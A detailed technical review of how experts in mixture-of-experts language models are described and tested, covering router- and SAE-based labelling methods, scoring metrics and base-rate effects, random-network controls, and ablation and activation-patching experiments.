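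The explainer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, reads all the groups, merges the similar ones and writes a single description. The description can have as many parts as the evidence calls for, and the prompt includes an instruction to say so if there is no clear pattern. For expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description has four parts, which would hardly fit in a 12-word sentence: words for bruises and other injuries; code, formulas and legal citations; the last parts of brand names, such as those of microscope makers; and electronic components such as diodes.

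RouterInterp cannot identify what the expert does once it runs, because the method doesn't use the expert's output. It would give the same description for an expert that produced only zeros.

The rule that each latent belongs to only one expert also makes the descriptions less complete. The router in gpt-oss-20b selects four of 32 experts for every token, so a latent that matters to routing will often make several experts more likely to be selected. Assigning it to one of them makes the descriptions more distinct by leaving a true statement out of the others. An explanation of expert 2 that doesn't mention poetry is therefore weak evidence that poetry plays no part in selecting it.

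Most latents appear in no description. Each expert's description uses 45, so a layer of gpt-oss-20b uses 1,440 of the SAE's 131,072 latents, or 1.1 per cent, and a layer of OLMoE uses at most 8.8 per cent. Many of the others may be irrelevant to routing, but predictions of routing kept improving slowly as the researchers added latents beyond about 50. They stopped at 45 because each additional latent made the descriptions longer and improved them less than the one before.

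The SAE reads the residual stream before the layer's attention sublayer, while the router reads it afterwards. If attention brings in a fact from earlier in the text and the router uses it in the same layer, no latent at that token will show it. The explainer might still infer the connection from the surrounding text.

### Splitting each latent between the experts

Zhuo and colleagues also use an SAE, but they train it on what the MoE layer writes and not on what the layer reads. Their exact split of a latent between the experts follows directly from the encoder. With y as the layer's output, an active latent i has the value

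zᵢ = wᵢ · y + cᵢ

where wᵢ is again the latent's row in the encoder and cᵢ a constant. Since y is a weighted sum, and the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, this equals

zᵢ = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + cᵢ

Each term in the sum belongs to one expert. The sum remains exact after the TopK step, which sets some latents to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Splitting up a next-token score, by contrast, requires an approximation because of the final normalisation step.

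The researchers then calculate each expert's share of a latent by setting negative terms in the equation to zero, leaving out the constant, and dividing each positive term by the sum of the positive terms. Suppose three experts contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 to a latent and the constant is 0.1, so the latent's value is 0.5. The first two experts get shares of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, and the third gets zero, even though removing its term would change the latent by 0.4, more than removing the second expert's 0.3. The researchers exclude negative terms because an expert that pushes a latent down far enough makes it inactive, which removes it from the data, so any statistics on negative terms would miss the strongest cases. The method therefore doesn't describe what experts suppress. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of 1.29 of the eight experts had a negative term for each active latent.

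#### How concentrated the contributions are

For each active latent on each token, Zhuo and colleagues sorted the eight shares from largest to smallest and then averaged each position over 1.5 billion tokens of text. They did the same with the router weights, which in this model also sum to one. In layer 30, the results were:

| Position | Router weight | Share of a latent's activation |
|---|---|---|
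| Highest | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| Second | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| Third | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| Lowest | 0.074 | 0.005 |

On average, one expert supplies about half of a latent's activation, although the largest router weight is less than a quarter of the total. The expert that contributes most to the activation need not be the one with the largest router weight. Layers 4 and 46 showed the same pattern.

Some concentration is inevitable when you sort eight unequal numbers. If you break a stick at seven random points, the longest of the eight pieces averages 0.34 of the stick's length. The router weights are more even than those pieces and the shares are much less even, so the result seems to be more than an effect of sorting. A stronger test would repeat the calculation with random directions instead of the latents, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT.

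The sorted averages also do not show whether the same expert contributes the most each time. To find out, the researchers compute each expert's average share of a latent over the tokens where the latent is active, counting zero where the router did not select the expert. They say an expert dominates a latent if this average is at least 0.2. An expert that supplies 90 per cent of a latent on a quarter of those tokens and never runs on the others therefore dominates it, with an average of 0.225, while an expert that supplies 19 per cent every time does not.

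In layer 30, 62.1 per cent of the latents have exactly one dominating expert, 23.0 per cent have two, and 13.6 per cent have none. Zhuo and colleagues point out that the threshold of 0.2 is far above the 0.008 that each expert would get from an even split among all 128. That comparison is rather generous, because only eight experts run on a token and a latent that is active in one narrow context may get the same eight every time. An even split would then give each of them 0.125. This is still below 0.2, so the finding that most latents have a single dominating expert is still informative about the experts.

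The researchers then describe each expert using the set of latents it dominates. In layer 30, these sets contain about 9,200 latents on average. The researchers have GPT-5.5 explain a sample of them, giving it the ten contexts, the tokens that each latent promotes and suppresses most, and the layer's depth. GPT-5.5 can also answer "Uninterpretable". The researchers count the words in all the explanations and draw a word cloud in which the most common words are largest.

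### What routed tokens hide about expert 72

The tokens routed to expert 72 in layer 30 are mostly function words, which could be prominent just because they are common everywhere. Zhuo and colleagues therefore made a second word cloud, removing the five most frequent function words and weighting each remaining token by how informative it is about whether the router selects the expert. A token that is common throughout the text but no more common among the expert's own tokens gets little weight. The second cloud was more informative, but algorithms, one of the expert's two themes, was still barely readable. The cloud of latent explanations clearly shows algorithms alongside exercise and health.

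Reweighting fails because the theme does not depend on which tokens appear. For example, one latent activates on the "<=" sign in a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The same sign appears in all sorts of code and mathematics, so no statistic about the sign alone could identify binary search. But by layer 30, the residual stream at that sign carries information about the preceding lines. The latent responds to this information, and GPT-5.5, which is given the surrounding text, labels the latent "Binary search loop condition". Something similar probably happens with the function words, since the stream at a word like "the" can also carry a lot of information about the passage.

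It is harder to say how much of what expert 72 does falls under the two themes, because the word cloud counts every latent equally. A latent that is active once in a hundred million tokens counts as much as one active in every paragraph. SAEs also sometimes split one feature across several latents, as the researchers note. If this SAE divided algorithms into 200 latents and exercise into 20, algorithms would look ten times as prominent, regardless of how much the expert contributes to each. Weighting each latent by the expert's total contribution to it would give a better estimate.

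The word cloud leaves out some of the layer's output, because the SAE for layer 30 fails to reconstruct 25.1 per cent of the variance in that output, compared with 12.6 per cent in layer 4 and 7.6 per cent in layer 46. The split between experts is exact for the latents but does not cover the missing quarter, and all the published descriptions of experts come from layer 30. More information is lost in the last step, when GPT-5.5 names an expert in at most nine words without seeing the explanations behind the word cloud. If an expert has more themes than will fit, GPT-5.5 is prompted to keep the heaviest and drop the others.

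## How descriptions are scored

A good description of a component should let someone predict when the component will be active in text they have not seen. Researchers test this by giving the description to a scorer, usually a language model, along with new passages. The score also depends on the scorer, its instructions and the choice of passages. One method for labelling experts scored above 0.8 in one paper and 0.305 in another, and the two tests differed in almost every respect.

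### Predicting activity from a description

Bills and colleagues proposed the original version of this test, called simulation, in 2023. A language model reads the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a passage, and the score depends on the correlation between the predicted and real activations (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

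Correlation can be high even when the predicted activations are inaccurate. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Predictions of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1 correlate perfectly with these, although they are half the size. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 have a correlation of 0.97, although they miss one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active. A description can therefore leave out a component's weaker uses and still score almost as well. Simulation also takes a lot of compute, and it requires a single activation for each token, which an expert doesn't have.

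In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that need less compute, in which the scorer answers only yes or no. In detection, the scorer reads several passages and says which contain tokens that activate the component. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the component. They found that fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores, which is why Heap and colleagues mainly use fuzzing.

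Suppose a latent is active only on an opening bracket after a function name. The description "Python code" could score well on detection if most of the inactive passages were ordinary prose, but it would score badly on fuzzing if the test included Python passages with the wrong tokens marked. Neither test accounts for how strongly the component is active, so a description isn't penalised for failing to distinguish weak activations from strong ones. None of the three methods shows how the component affects the model's output, which requires separate experiments.

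Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. both score descriptions of experts using a mixture of detection and fuzzing. The scorer reads short passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether each passage fits the description.

### False alarms and misses

A scorer can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a passage in which the component was inactive, which is a false alarm, or reject one in which the component was active, which is a miss. The F1 score combines precision (the share of accepted passages that were really active) and recall (the share of active passages that the scorer accepted):

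F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023 to check for the two kinds of mistake separately, which is useful because a single combined score can hide the difference between them. When Lasy and colleagues gave the explainer only a list of the token pairs that most often accompany an expert in gpt-oss-20b, its descriptions had an average precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.59. When they gave it whole passages instead, precision fell to 0.30 and recall rose to 0.81. The average F1 score was 0.417 in both cases, although the descriptions from token pairs were too narrow and those from whole passages were too broad.

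The failures that Herbst and colleagues analysed are mostly misses. The label about common abbreviations had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3. The label about verbs of achievement also had perfect precision, but this is very weak evidence because the scorer accepted only one passage.

A description with good precision and recall may still be wrong, because a different description might pick out the same passages. For example, expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE was labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", and the label earned an F1 score of 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues studied this expert more closely, they concluded that it responds to patterns of letters and not to meaning. It is most active on fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and it promotes other fragments that look similar. One of the example passages is about GuruFocus,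 a financial website. Many Asian and African names contain these fragments, so the label worked well on the test passages. A better test would have included the same fragments in unrelated English words, along with Asian and African names that lack them.

### Why the same method scored 0.8 and 0.305

Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most of the experts they labelled. The average was highest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where scores were often above 0.9. When Lasy and colleagues re-ran the method on OLMoE, it averaged 0.305, while their own method, RouterInterp, averaged 0.602. On gpt-oss-20b, the two methods averaged 0.383 and 0.492 respectively.

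It would be wrong to conclude that the original scores were inflated by a factor of more than two. Lasy and colleagues themselves say that the absolute scores in the two papers are not directly comparable. The main differences are:

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages | 10 from the expert's 40 strongest | 15 with at least one token routed to the expert |
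| Inactive passages | 10 from the strongest passages of other experts in the layer | 85 in which the router never selected the expert |
| Share of active passages | 50% | 15% |
| Meaning of "active" | Large weighted output | Selected by the router |
| Explainer | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Scorer | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Scorer's answer | 0 or 1 | 0 to 4, with 2 or more counting as a match |
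| Text | The Pile, without copyrighted material | The Pile |
| Models | OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b |

The papers also cover different layers. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, while Lasy and colleagues plot results for layers 3, 11 and 15.

Lasy and colleagues used the original explainer prompt and way of ranking passages, but had a different language model write new labels. Their 0.305 is therefore a score for the method with a new explainer, not a second score for the labels Herbst and colleagues published.

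The scorer's instructions were also very different. In the original test, the scorer answers 1 if the highlighted tokens fit the label, and 0 if they clearly violate it or are unrelated to it. The prompt does tell the scorer to check the label against the highlighted tokens, not just the general topic. The stricter prompt tells the scorer to be a "conservative classifier" and warns against false positives. The scorer gives each passage up to 4 points, and 2 or more count as a match. A plausible but incomplete match gets 2 points, while a passage that shares only a word or a broad subject with the description gets 1.

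Lasy and colleagues also highlighted random tokens in the inactive passages. They drew the number of highlights from the numbers in the active passages, so the scorer couldn't tell the two groups apart by counting highlights.

#### The effect of the base rate

The share of active passages affects the F1 score even if the scorer behaves in exactly the same way. If p is that share, r is the recall and f is the share of inactive passages that the scorer wrongly accepts, then

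F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

A scorer that accepts every passage has r = 1 and f = 1, so its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). Lasy and colleagues note that this baseline is 0.67 when equal numbers of passages are active and inactive, but only 0.26 when 15 per cent are active. A score of 0.6 would therefore be below the baseline on the original test and well above it on the later one.

The same thing happens with a competent scorer. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of the active passages and 20 per cent of the inactive ones. On average, it would get these results:

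| | 10 active, 10 inactive | 15 active, 85 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 13.5 |
| Misses | 1 | 1.5 |
| False alarms | 2 | 17 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.59 |

In the second test, the scorer is no less accurate on either kind of passage, but it has more inactive passages to accept by mistake.

The base rate can't explain the whole gap, however. When the active share falls to 15 per cent, a label that scored 0.8 on the balanced test still scores 0.8 if all its errors are misses, but 0.41 if they are all false alarms. This change alone can't lower the score any further, and 0.41 is still well above 0.305.

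Lasy and colleagues also found that 19 per cent of the labels in OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero. A label scores zero when the scorer recognises none of the 15 active passages, and adding inactive passages cannot cause that. These failures don't account for the rest of the gap either, since the other 81 per cent of labels would have averaged only about 0.38.

#### What else could explain the gap

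Scores probably depend heavily on which active passages are used. Herbst and colleagues test each label on passages from the same top 40 that the explainer's passages came from, so a label can pass even if it describes the expert only at its most active. Lasy and colleagues accept any passage in which the router selected the expert at least once, however small its output was. A short label about the expert's most active cases will often not fit these passages.

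The later test also uses the labels to predict routing, although they were meant to describe an expert's role. A label such as "closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces" partly describes what the expert writes. It could describe that accurately and still be a poor predictor of when the router selects the expert.

The stricter prompt must have lowered some scores, but it is hard to say by how much. In the five analysed failures, the original scorer rejected most of the valid passages because they didn't fit the label literally, so it was not always lenient. Using the same language model to write and score the original labels may also have affected the scores, since a model might apply its own vague wording more accurately than another model would. Neither paper varies these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap each one explains. Scoring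 the published labels on both sets of passages, with both prompts, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

#### Comparing methods within one test

The comparison between 0.305 and 0.602 is fairer, because both methods had the same explainer, scorer and test passages. It is good evidence that RouterInterp describes routing better, but much weaker evidence about which method better describes what experts do, since RouterInterp was designed to explain routing and its descriptions can be as long as necessary.

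The base rate can affect even the ranking of methods tested on the same passages. On gpt-oss-20b, a version of RouterInterp had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. With 15 active and 85 inactive passages, this implies that the scorer accepted about 13 per cent of the inactive ones. The same calculation gives about 33 per cent for the descriptions written from whole passages. RouterInterp had the higher F1 score, at 0.495 compared with 0.417. But if those rates held on a balanced test, the whole-passage descriptions would score higher, at about 0.76 compared with 0.72, because their high recall would count for more. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many experts, but they show why papers should report the recall and the false-alarm rate as well as the F1 score.

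Lasy and colleagues chose 15 per cent to approximate the share of tokens that an average expert receives, which is 12.5 per cent in both models. But their test examples are passages, and a passage has many chances to include a token routed to the expert. If an expert ran on each token independently with a probability of one in eight, it would run at least once in 98.6 per cent of 32-token passages. Real routing is not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, passages in which an expert never runs may be unusual text, and 15 per cent isn't obviously the right share for them.

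Neither test concentrates on near misses, which are inactive passages that closely resemble active ones. RouterInterp's explainer is given some, but the scorer's inactive passages are drawn at random from those where the expert is inactive, and most may be easy to reject. Near misses would be a harder and more informative test of whether a description is precise.

### Agreement between people and model scorers

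A language model might apply a description differently from a human reader, and its scores would then be weak evidence of whether people can use the description. Lasy and colleagues checked this on 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Two people each labelled every passage without knowing the answers, and the researchers compared the two sets of labels with each other and with the model's.

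| | Two people | Person and model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.807 | 0.857 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.487 | 0.602 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If a is the actual agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The correction is large here because the same answer accounted for most of each person's judgements. Based on their figures, chance alone would produce agreement on about 62 per cent of passages, so their 81 per cent is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

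The model agreed with human raters at least as well as they agreed with each other, although the difference was not statistically significant. This supports using GPT-5.6 Luna in place of a human rater under the strict prompt. The check was small, with only one layer and two raters per passage, and it doesn't extend to the Gemini scorer in the earlier study.

People can agree that a passage fits a description even when the description is wrong. For example, everyone could agree that a passage contains an Asian name when the expert is responding to a pair of letters. The moderate agreement between people also suggests that the descriptions or the instructions leave a good deal of room for interpretation, which a better scorer could not remove.

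### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of places tested, so some passed the statistical test by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has a similar problem and that correcting for multiple tests will not be enough to solve it.

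They demonstrate this with a version of BERT whose weights are entirely random. They ran 300 sentences from the film website IMDb through it, averaged the token vectors in each sentence, and looked for signs of whether the sentence was positive or negative. Several principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, correlated with sentiment. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with some accuracy. The researchers describe the results as highly significant, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment or language.

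Luck could explain some of the correlations, but it is a less convincing explanation for the probe's success, because the researchers tested the probe on held-out sentences. More likely, the probe succeeds because a random network still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". If so, the activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes straight from the words. Méloux and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a probe can find information that the network never uses.

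The obvious remedy is to apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights, and to take a finding seriously only if the trained network does better. Using many random networks makes this a statistical test. For instance, if training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring all of 99 random ones. Méloux and colleagues report that a test of this kind eliminated some false discoveries from probing and made the remaining effects much smaller. They still call it "a very low bar", because a method can pass it and be unable to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

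#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues applied this kind of control to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of the model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance;
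- the same, except that the model kept its trained input and output embeddings, the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into next-token scores;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so that even the same word had a different vector each time.

They expected descriptions of the noise version to do no better than chance, because its activations carry no consistent information about the text. The other random versions are a harder comparison because they receive real text, even though their layers contain no learned computation.

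The main SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and kept 32 latents active at a time. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them and score the descriptions by fuzzing. They measured the results by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Unlike F1, this measure does not depend on the share of correct examples.

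In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version was close to chance. SAEs on random models also reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs on trained ones. The findings held with different numbers of latents and, in a subset of experiments, with a billion training tokens. A high average score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

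One measure did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is divided equally between eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that many of their latents respond to one or a few particular words. A description such as "active on the word *however*" is easy to write and score, and it may be accurate even if the network has learned nothing.

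Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why SAEs work so well on random networks. Text may already have a sparse structure, since any one concept appears rarely, and a random network may mostly preserve that structure. Alternatively, random layers may make activations sparser. They show with small artificial networks that both explanations are plausible, but don't decide between them. They also concede that a random network performs a simple computation of its own, which an SAE could be describing faithfully.

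Other researchers' results limit how far the finding generalises. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues found something similar in their smallest models, where random versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs trained on chess games extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. This explanation seems reasonable, although neither result tests it directly.

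The latents of a trained model may still be meaningful. For example, the latent in Qwen3-30B-A3B that is active at "<=" only in a binary search would be surprising to find in a random network. But its fuzzing score might be no higher than that of a latent for a single word, so researchers who want to show that a model has learned something abstract need to measure abstractness separately.

#### What a random control would add for experts

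Neither Herbst and colleagues nor Lasy and colleagues report scores for experts in a randomised model. Some experts in such a model would still receive certain tokens disproportionately often. The router is a fixed map, so it tends to send similar vectors to the same experts, and in a random network the most similar vectors often belong to the same word. An explainer might produce a label based on those words that scores well.

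As a partial substitute, Lasy and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that most often accompany each expert, and predicted that the expert was active whenever a highlighted token was on its list. This scored 0.342 on OLMoE and 0.299 on gpt-oss-20b, a little above the 0.26 for accepting everything. RouterInterp scored well above both, at 0.602 and 0.492, so its descriptions contain more than a list of common tokens. The re-run method scored below the list on OLMoE and above it on gpt-oss-20b. A token list might do much better on the original balanced test, where an expert's ten strongest passages may repeat the same few words. Without testing a list there, it is unclear how much of an F1 score above 0.8 comes from recognising familiar words.

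## When a description supports a causal claim

A description such as "this expert closes LaTeX brackets" could mean that the expert runs near brackets, that it raises the score of a closing bracket, or that the model would leave brackets open without it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### A ladder of claims

In the table, X is a property of the input and Y is some measurable part of the output, such as the probability of a closing bracket.

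| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The component responds to X | Predict its activity on new text, including near misses |
| It contributes to Y | Measure how far its output moves Y |
| Y needs it | Remove it, and check that Y falls by more than it does after removing a comparable component |
| It suffices for Y | Switch it on, or restore it, where Y would not otherwise occur |
| It computes Y by a stated mechanism | Change the intermediate steps, and check that Y changes as the mechanism predicts |

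The order reflects difficulty only roughly. When either of two components can produce Y alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. When Y requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

A component can respond to a concept without helping the model produce it. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) picked nine concepts and found the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B's router most often selects for each concept's words. They then forced the router to select those experts on neutral text. Forcing the nature experts made nature words less likely than forcing random experts did, and made religion words more likely. So these experts respond to nature words but don't seem to help produce them.

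An expert can also contribute to an output that would be the same without it. Suppose an expert adds 2 to the score of a token that leads its nearest rival by 6. Removing the expert cuts the lead to 4, but the model still chooses the same token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed seven of the eight experts running at a single early or middle layer of OLMoE, and the average loss hardly changed.

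It is easier to find parts that a model needs but that aren't enough on their own. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) studied small MoE models that they had trained themselves. In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), they set the output of every expert in one model to zero. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 33.9 to 494.5. The model needs its experts, but they would not be enough without attention, because only attention moves information between tokens.

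Finally, forcing a set of experts can be enough to produce an output even if the experts cause much of it indirectly. Athmaram and colleagues forced the colon in a Python type annotation, such as "total: float", through the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses for the colon in a clock time. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9 to 79 per cent. When the researchers forced these experts for only the first four tokens, the share still reached 60 per cent. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from digits already generated, which make further digits likely, rather than from the experts pushing the model towards a digit at every step.

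### The trigger-target test

Herbst and colleagues present one experiment as causal support for their labels. They drew 30 OLMoE experts at random from layers 4, 9 and 14. For each expert, a language model wrote 20 prompts from the label alone, and they checked the prompts by hand. Each prompt has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

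They then ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much an expert's output adds to the target's score:

A = L(g E(x)) · u

Here g E(x) is the expert's weighted output, L is a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation step, and u is the direction that the model uses to score the target word. On most prompts, the expert under test ranked first or at least in the top eight. On control prompts, which the language model had written for other experts in the same layer, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time.

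That 80 per cent is unimpressive compared with the base rate. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert goes unselected on 87.5 per cent of tokens whatever the text. The control prompts used these experts slightly more often than average. But the contrast with the matched prompts, where the router consistently selected the expert, shows that the labels predict routing on new text.

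Knowing that an expert ranks in the top eight adds little to knowing that it ran and raised the target's score. Only eight of the 64 experts run, and the rest contribute exactly zero, so any expert that runs and raises the score must be in the top eight. Ranking first is better evidence, because an expert with no special connection to the target would rank first in only about one in eight of the cases where it ran.

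The attribution is also not fully independent of the label, because the explainer had seen the tokens that each expert's output promotes, and the researchers found those tokens with nearly the same projection that the test uses. The test therefore shows that a pattern in the old examples continues in new ones. A more demanding test would have included wrong targets as well as wrong prompts. An expert that promotes "room" after "the elephant in the" might promote "kitchen" just as much, and the published ranking would not reveal this.

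The label for expert 60 in layer 9 describes Asian and African names, but the expert seems to respond to fragments of spelling. The test cannot correct a label like this either, because the expert's test prompts mention Tokyo, Dhaka and Narendra Modi, so it could pass under either description.

The most important limitation is that the researchers attributed the model's output to its experts without intervening on any of them. The estimate covers only direct effects, but an expert in layer 4 can also affect the output through eleven later layers. The test supports the claim that many of these experts contribute directly to the words their labels imply. It doesn't show that the experts are necessary, and Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations. They could do this on the same 600 prompts by removing each expert in turn and comparing the fall in the target's probability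 with the fall after removing another active expert.

### Removing an expert

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and running the rest of the model. To ablate an expert, the researcher must also decide what happens to the other experts. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the top two run, and their weights must sum to one, as in Mixtral. The researcher wants to remove expert 1.

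| | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 | Weight of expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Zero the output of expert 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Zero it and rescale what remains | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bar it from selection and reroute | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Zeroing isolates what expert 1 was adding on this token. Rerouting is closer to what would happen if an engineer deleted the expert permanently, but it combines the loss of expert 1 with a near tripling of expert 2's contribution and the addition of expert 3. If the output barely changes after rerouting, expert 1 may have done little, or expert 3 may be a good substitute.

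Intervening at one layer changes the residual stream that later layers receive, so their routers may select different experts. Researchers usually allow this because they want the total effect, but they can still hold the routing fixed at the layer under study. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) did this in OLMoE. It removed part of the input to the selected experts, kept that layer's expert selection and routing weights unchanged, and let the later layers run normally. Any change in the loss therefore had to start with what those experts computed, not with a different choice of experts at that layer.

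Zero is not necessarily a neutral replacement for a unit's activation, but the average is not always gentler, even though it is closer to what the rest of the network normally receives. In the image classifiers studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero.

Engmann and colleagues used ablation to check whether routing statistics identify important experts. Engineers who shrink MoE models often rank experts by such statistics and delete the lowest-ranked ones. The study tested four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, its average router weight when selected, and the average size and variability of its activations. It covered five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 combinations of statistic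 and layer.

For each combination, the researchers took 200 token positions. At each position, they zeroed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and recorded the change in loss, then did the same for the lowest. If the statistic measured importance, removing the highest-ranked expert would usually increase the loss more. None of the 60 combinations showed this reliably after correction for the number of tests. The effects were all below 0.23 standard deviations, and their signs were inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that samples this small could have missed weak relationships.

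They also ranked the experts by router weight on the particular token, instead of by average weight over the whole text. This predicted the harm from removal in the last layer of OLMoE, with an effect of 0.231 standard deviations, but nowhere else. Engmann and colleagues describe the general mistake using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims, which separates associations from the results of interventions. How often an expert runs is an association, and it need not predict the effect of removing the expert.

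### Compensation by other components

A small effect after ablation is hard to interpret. The component may have done little, other components may already have been computing the same thing, or later components may have changed their output to compensate.

A layer can sometimes lose most of its active experts with little effect on the loss. Engmann and colleagues removed OLMoE's active experts one after another at 500 positions per layer, starting with the one with the largest router weight. At the layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. A rise of 0.083 nats is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 0.92. At layer 15, the loss rose by 0.155 nats after two removals and 0.431 after seven, the latter equivalent to multiplying the probability by 0.65. No layers follow layer 15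 to repair the damage, which may be part of the reason. However, importance was not concentrated in the last layer in the same way in the other two models, so the researchers leave the cause open.

The early experts may still matter. The experiment emptied one layer at a time and left the others intact, and parts that seem dispensable individually can be essential together. When Ternovtsii and Bilak zeroed the experts in every layer of their much smaller model, its perplexity rose more than fourteenfold.

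An experiment that removes a group of neurons needs a control for the group's size, because removing enough of any network will break it. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, removing the 10 per cent of expert neurons that ranked highest for code or mathematics reduced scores in that domain to near zero. Removing a random 10 per cent from every layer lowered scores by at most 15.86 points across nine tasks in six models. The choice of neurons therefore mattered much more than their number, although the result doesn't show which of the top-ranked neurons the model needed.

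Researchers met the same difficulty earlier with image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective a unit is for one class of image with the index

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and r its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. If selective units did the important work, removing them should have hurt most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the harm from removal was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing the selective units tended to do less harm.

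*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, replicated the finding for single units. But when the experimenters removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared beneficial, which suggests that redundancy had hidden its value.

### Restoring an expert's contribution

Activation patching works in the other direction. The researcher damages the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then copies one component's output from the undamaged run into the damaged one. If the model gives the right answer again, that output carried information that helps produce it.

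In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) applied this to prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They measured the score of the true answer, "Virginia", minus the score of a false one, "Milan".

1. Run the prompt normally and save the outputs of the MoE layers at the last token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the subject, "Virginia State Route 33".
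3. Replace one MoE layer's output at the last token with the saved one, and record how far the score difference recovers. The researchers call this the rescue.
4. At the best layer, restore one expert's contribution and leave the rest of the layer's output damaged.

In the last step, they add to the damaged output

δ = g E(x) from the normal run − g E(x) from the noised run

with either term set to zero if the router did not select the expert in that run. They do not reroute or rescale the other experts. The result therefore describes the expert's contribution under the routing that actually occurred, and not how the model would cope without it.

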